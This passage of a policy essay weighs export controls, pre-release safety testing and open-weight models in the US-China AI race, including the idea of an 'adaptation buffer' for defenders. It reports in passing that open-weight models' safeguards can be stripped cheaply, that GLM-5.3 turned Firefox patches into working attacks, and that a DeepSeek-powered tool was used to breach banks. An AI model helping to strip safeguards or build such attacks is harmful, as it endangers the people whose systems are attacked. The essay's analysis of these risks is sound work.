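The Entity List doesn't stop a Chinese company from publishing either. Z.ai is on the list and keeps releasing weights. Only Beijing could stop Chinese developers from publishing, and it has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to their best models. If it did, other open models would remain. On Raschka's figures, falling back from Kimi K3.1 Pro to Amazon's Ergo might add less than four months to the open-weight lag.

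Whoever makes the rules has to act before the weights are public, because a developer can switch off a closed model but can't recall weights that others have downloaded. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreigner access to two closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

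Moonshot couldn't have done the same with Kimi K3 after releasing it, because anyone who has the weights can copy them again. The House committees estimate that a user could strip out GLM-5.3's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of compute. A developer that waits can still publish later, but waiting only delays the spread of a capability until another developer publishes an equally strong model.

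### Safety tests for all capable models

Amodei wants developers to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. Testing wouldn't block any of the ways followers catch up, but it could stop some dangerous models from spreading. Since users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, useful tests would have to include versions without them.

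The United States could start testing quickly, because some companies already submit closed models for voluntary review. Chinese companies have no such arrangement with Washington, and Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective. Tests that delayed only American releases would also shorten the public lag.

The House committees warn that ordinary evaluations may not detect some differences in how Chinese models behave, and the same could be true of American models.

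### The arguments for leaving followers alone

Open weights make it harder for a few companies to control the most important technology. Such companies could set the price of AI and decide who may use it and for what, and one government order could cut off all their customers. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that customers lost access for nearly three weeks when Anthropic disabled Fable and Mythos. A business running an open-weight model on its own computers wouldn't have had that problem. The July letter's signatories call closed models potential single points of failure and argue that defenders need AI as capable as the attackers'.

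Open weights also help independent safety research. With the weights, a researcher can study what happens inside a model, retrain it, and repeat an experiment years later without asking the developer's permission. CAISI could check DeepSeek's claims because it ran V4 Pro on its own servers. Much of this research can use older or smaller models, so it doesn't require every frontier model to be open. But some dangerous behavior may appear only in the strongest models, and outsiders can't study those as thoroughly if they're all closed.

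Another objection is that limits on followers protect American companies from cheaper competitors such as Moonshot. Critics also said Anthropic was poorly placed to complain about copying, since it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The charge of protectionism is weaker against Anthropic than against supporters of a ban, because Amodei rejected a ban even though it would have protected his company most directly. However, the measures he supports would also hold back Anthropic's cheapest rivals. Whatever his motives, American customers would pay part of the cost of a longer lead.

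Chinese critics see a contradiction in Amodei's position. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who points out that Amodei says slowing AI worldwide will require cooperation with China, yet wants to slow China down and widen the American lead. The article comes from state media, but the objection is reasonable, since a country may not want to accept safety rules from a rival that is openly trying to hold it back. Anthropic instead expects China to negotiate more seriously if the United States is far ahead, but neither side offers much evidence.

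Bauschard doubts that a lead means much unless it gives one country a specific power over another, such as hacking tools that the other side can't detect or recover from. He also worries that a very large lead could start the conflict it was meant to prevent, which could make a 24-month lead more dangerous than an eight-month one. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI before that happened.

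### Would a longer lead be spent on safety?

A longer lead would allow a longer slowdown, but no one would have to slow down. In the better future Anthropic describes for 2028, the American lead is still growing, whereas it would be shrinking if American companies were using it to slow down.

Anthropic writes that the lead would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules for AI, but it also expects the United States to use the lead for economic growth, cyber defense and bargaining with China. Even in Amodei's 2025 example, only a quarter of a two-year lead goes to safety.

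The outlook is more hopeful in some race models, because a leader with a larger advantage can be more cautious. But those models usually include only one close rival, and a longer American lead over China wouldn't put OpenAI any further behind Anthropic. Without a law or agreement that slows all the American laboratories together, they would probably use most of a longer lead to move faster.

### Using the lag to prepare

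The lag is also useful to people who aren't building AI. In 2025 Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, proposed treating the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer". She argued that capabilities get cheaper so quickly that attempts to stop their spread will often fail, so society should use the time to strengthen its defenses.

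In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners, including Firefox's developers, access to Mythos Preview. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. By September, Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, according to an American laboratory's report, which the House committees cite. The partners had about five months to prepare, slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in hacking skills.

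In another test, published in October 2026, Epoch AI found that defenders may have little time to deliver an update once they fix a flaw. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before they send the update to users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A buffer of several months is enough to find and repair many flaws, but each repair can reveal the flaw to attackers, so defenders also have to deliver updates much faster.

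Some defenders get less time to prepare than others. Anthropic's partners could start in April, but a small bank or hospital may not hear about a new capability until it is public. Attackers also don't need the best open model. The House committees cite reports that a hacker used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026. If AI progress accelerates while the lag stays the same, defenders will have to prepare for a larger jump in capability in the same number of months.

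Some threats require a longer buffer than others. Software companies can send out a fix in days. Amodei fears that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while building a defense would take years even if everything went well. A 24-month lead might still be too short for a threat like that.
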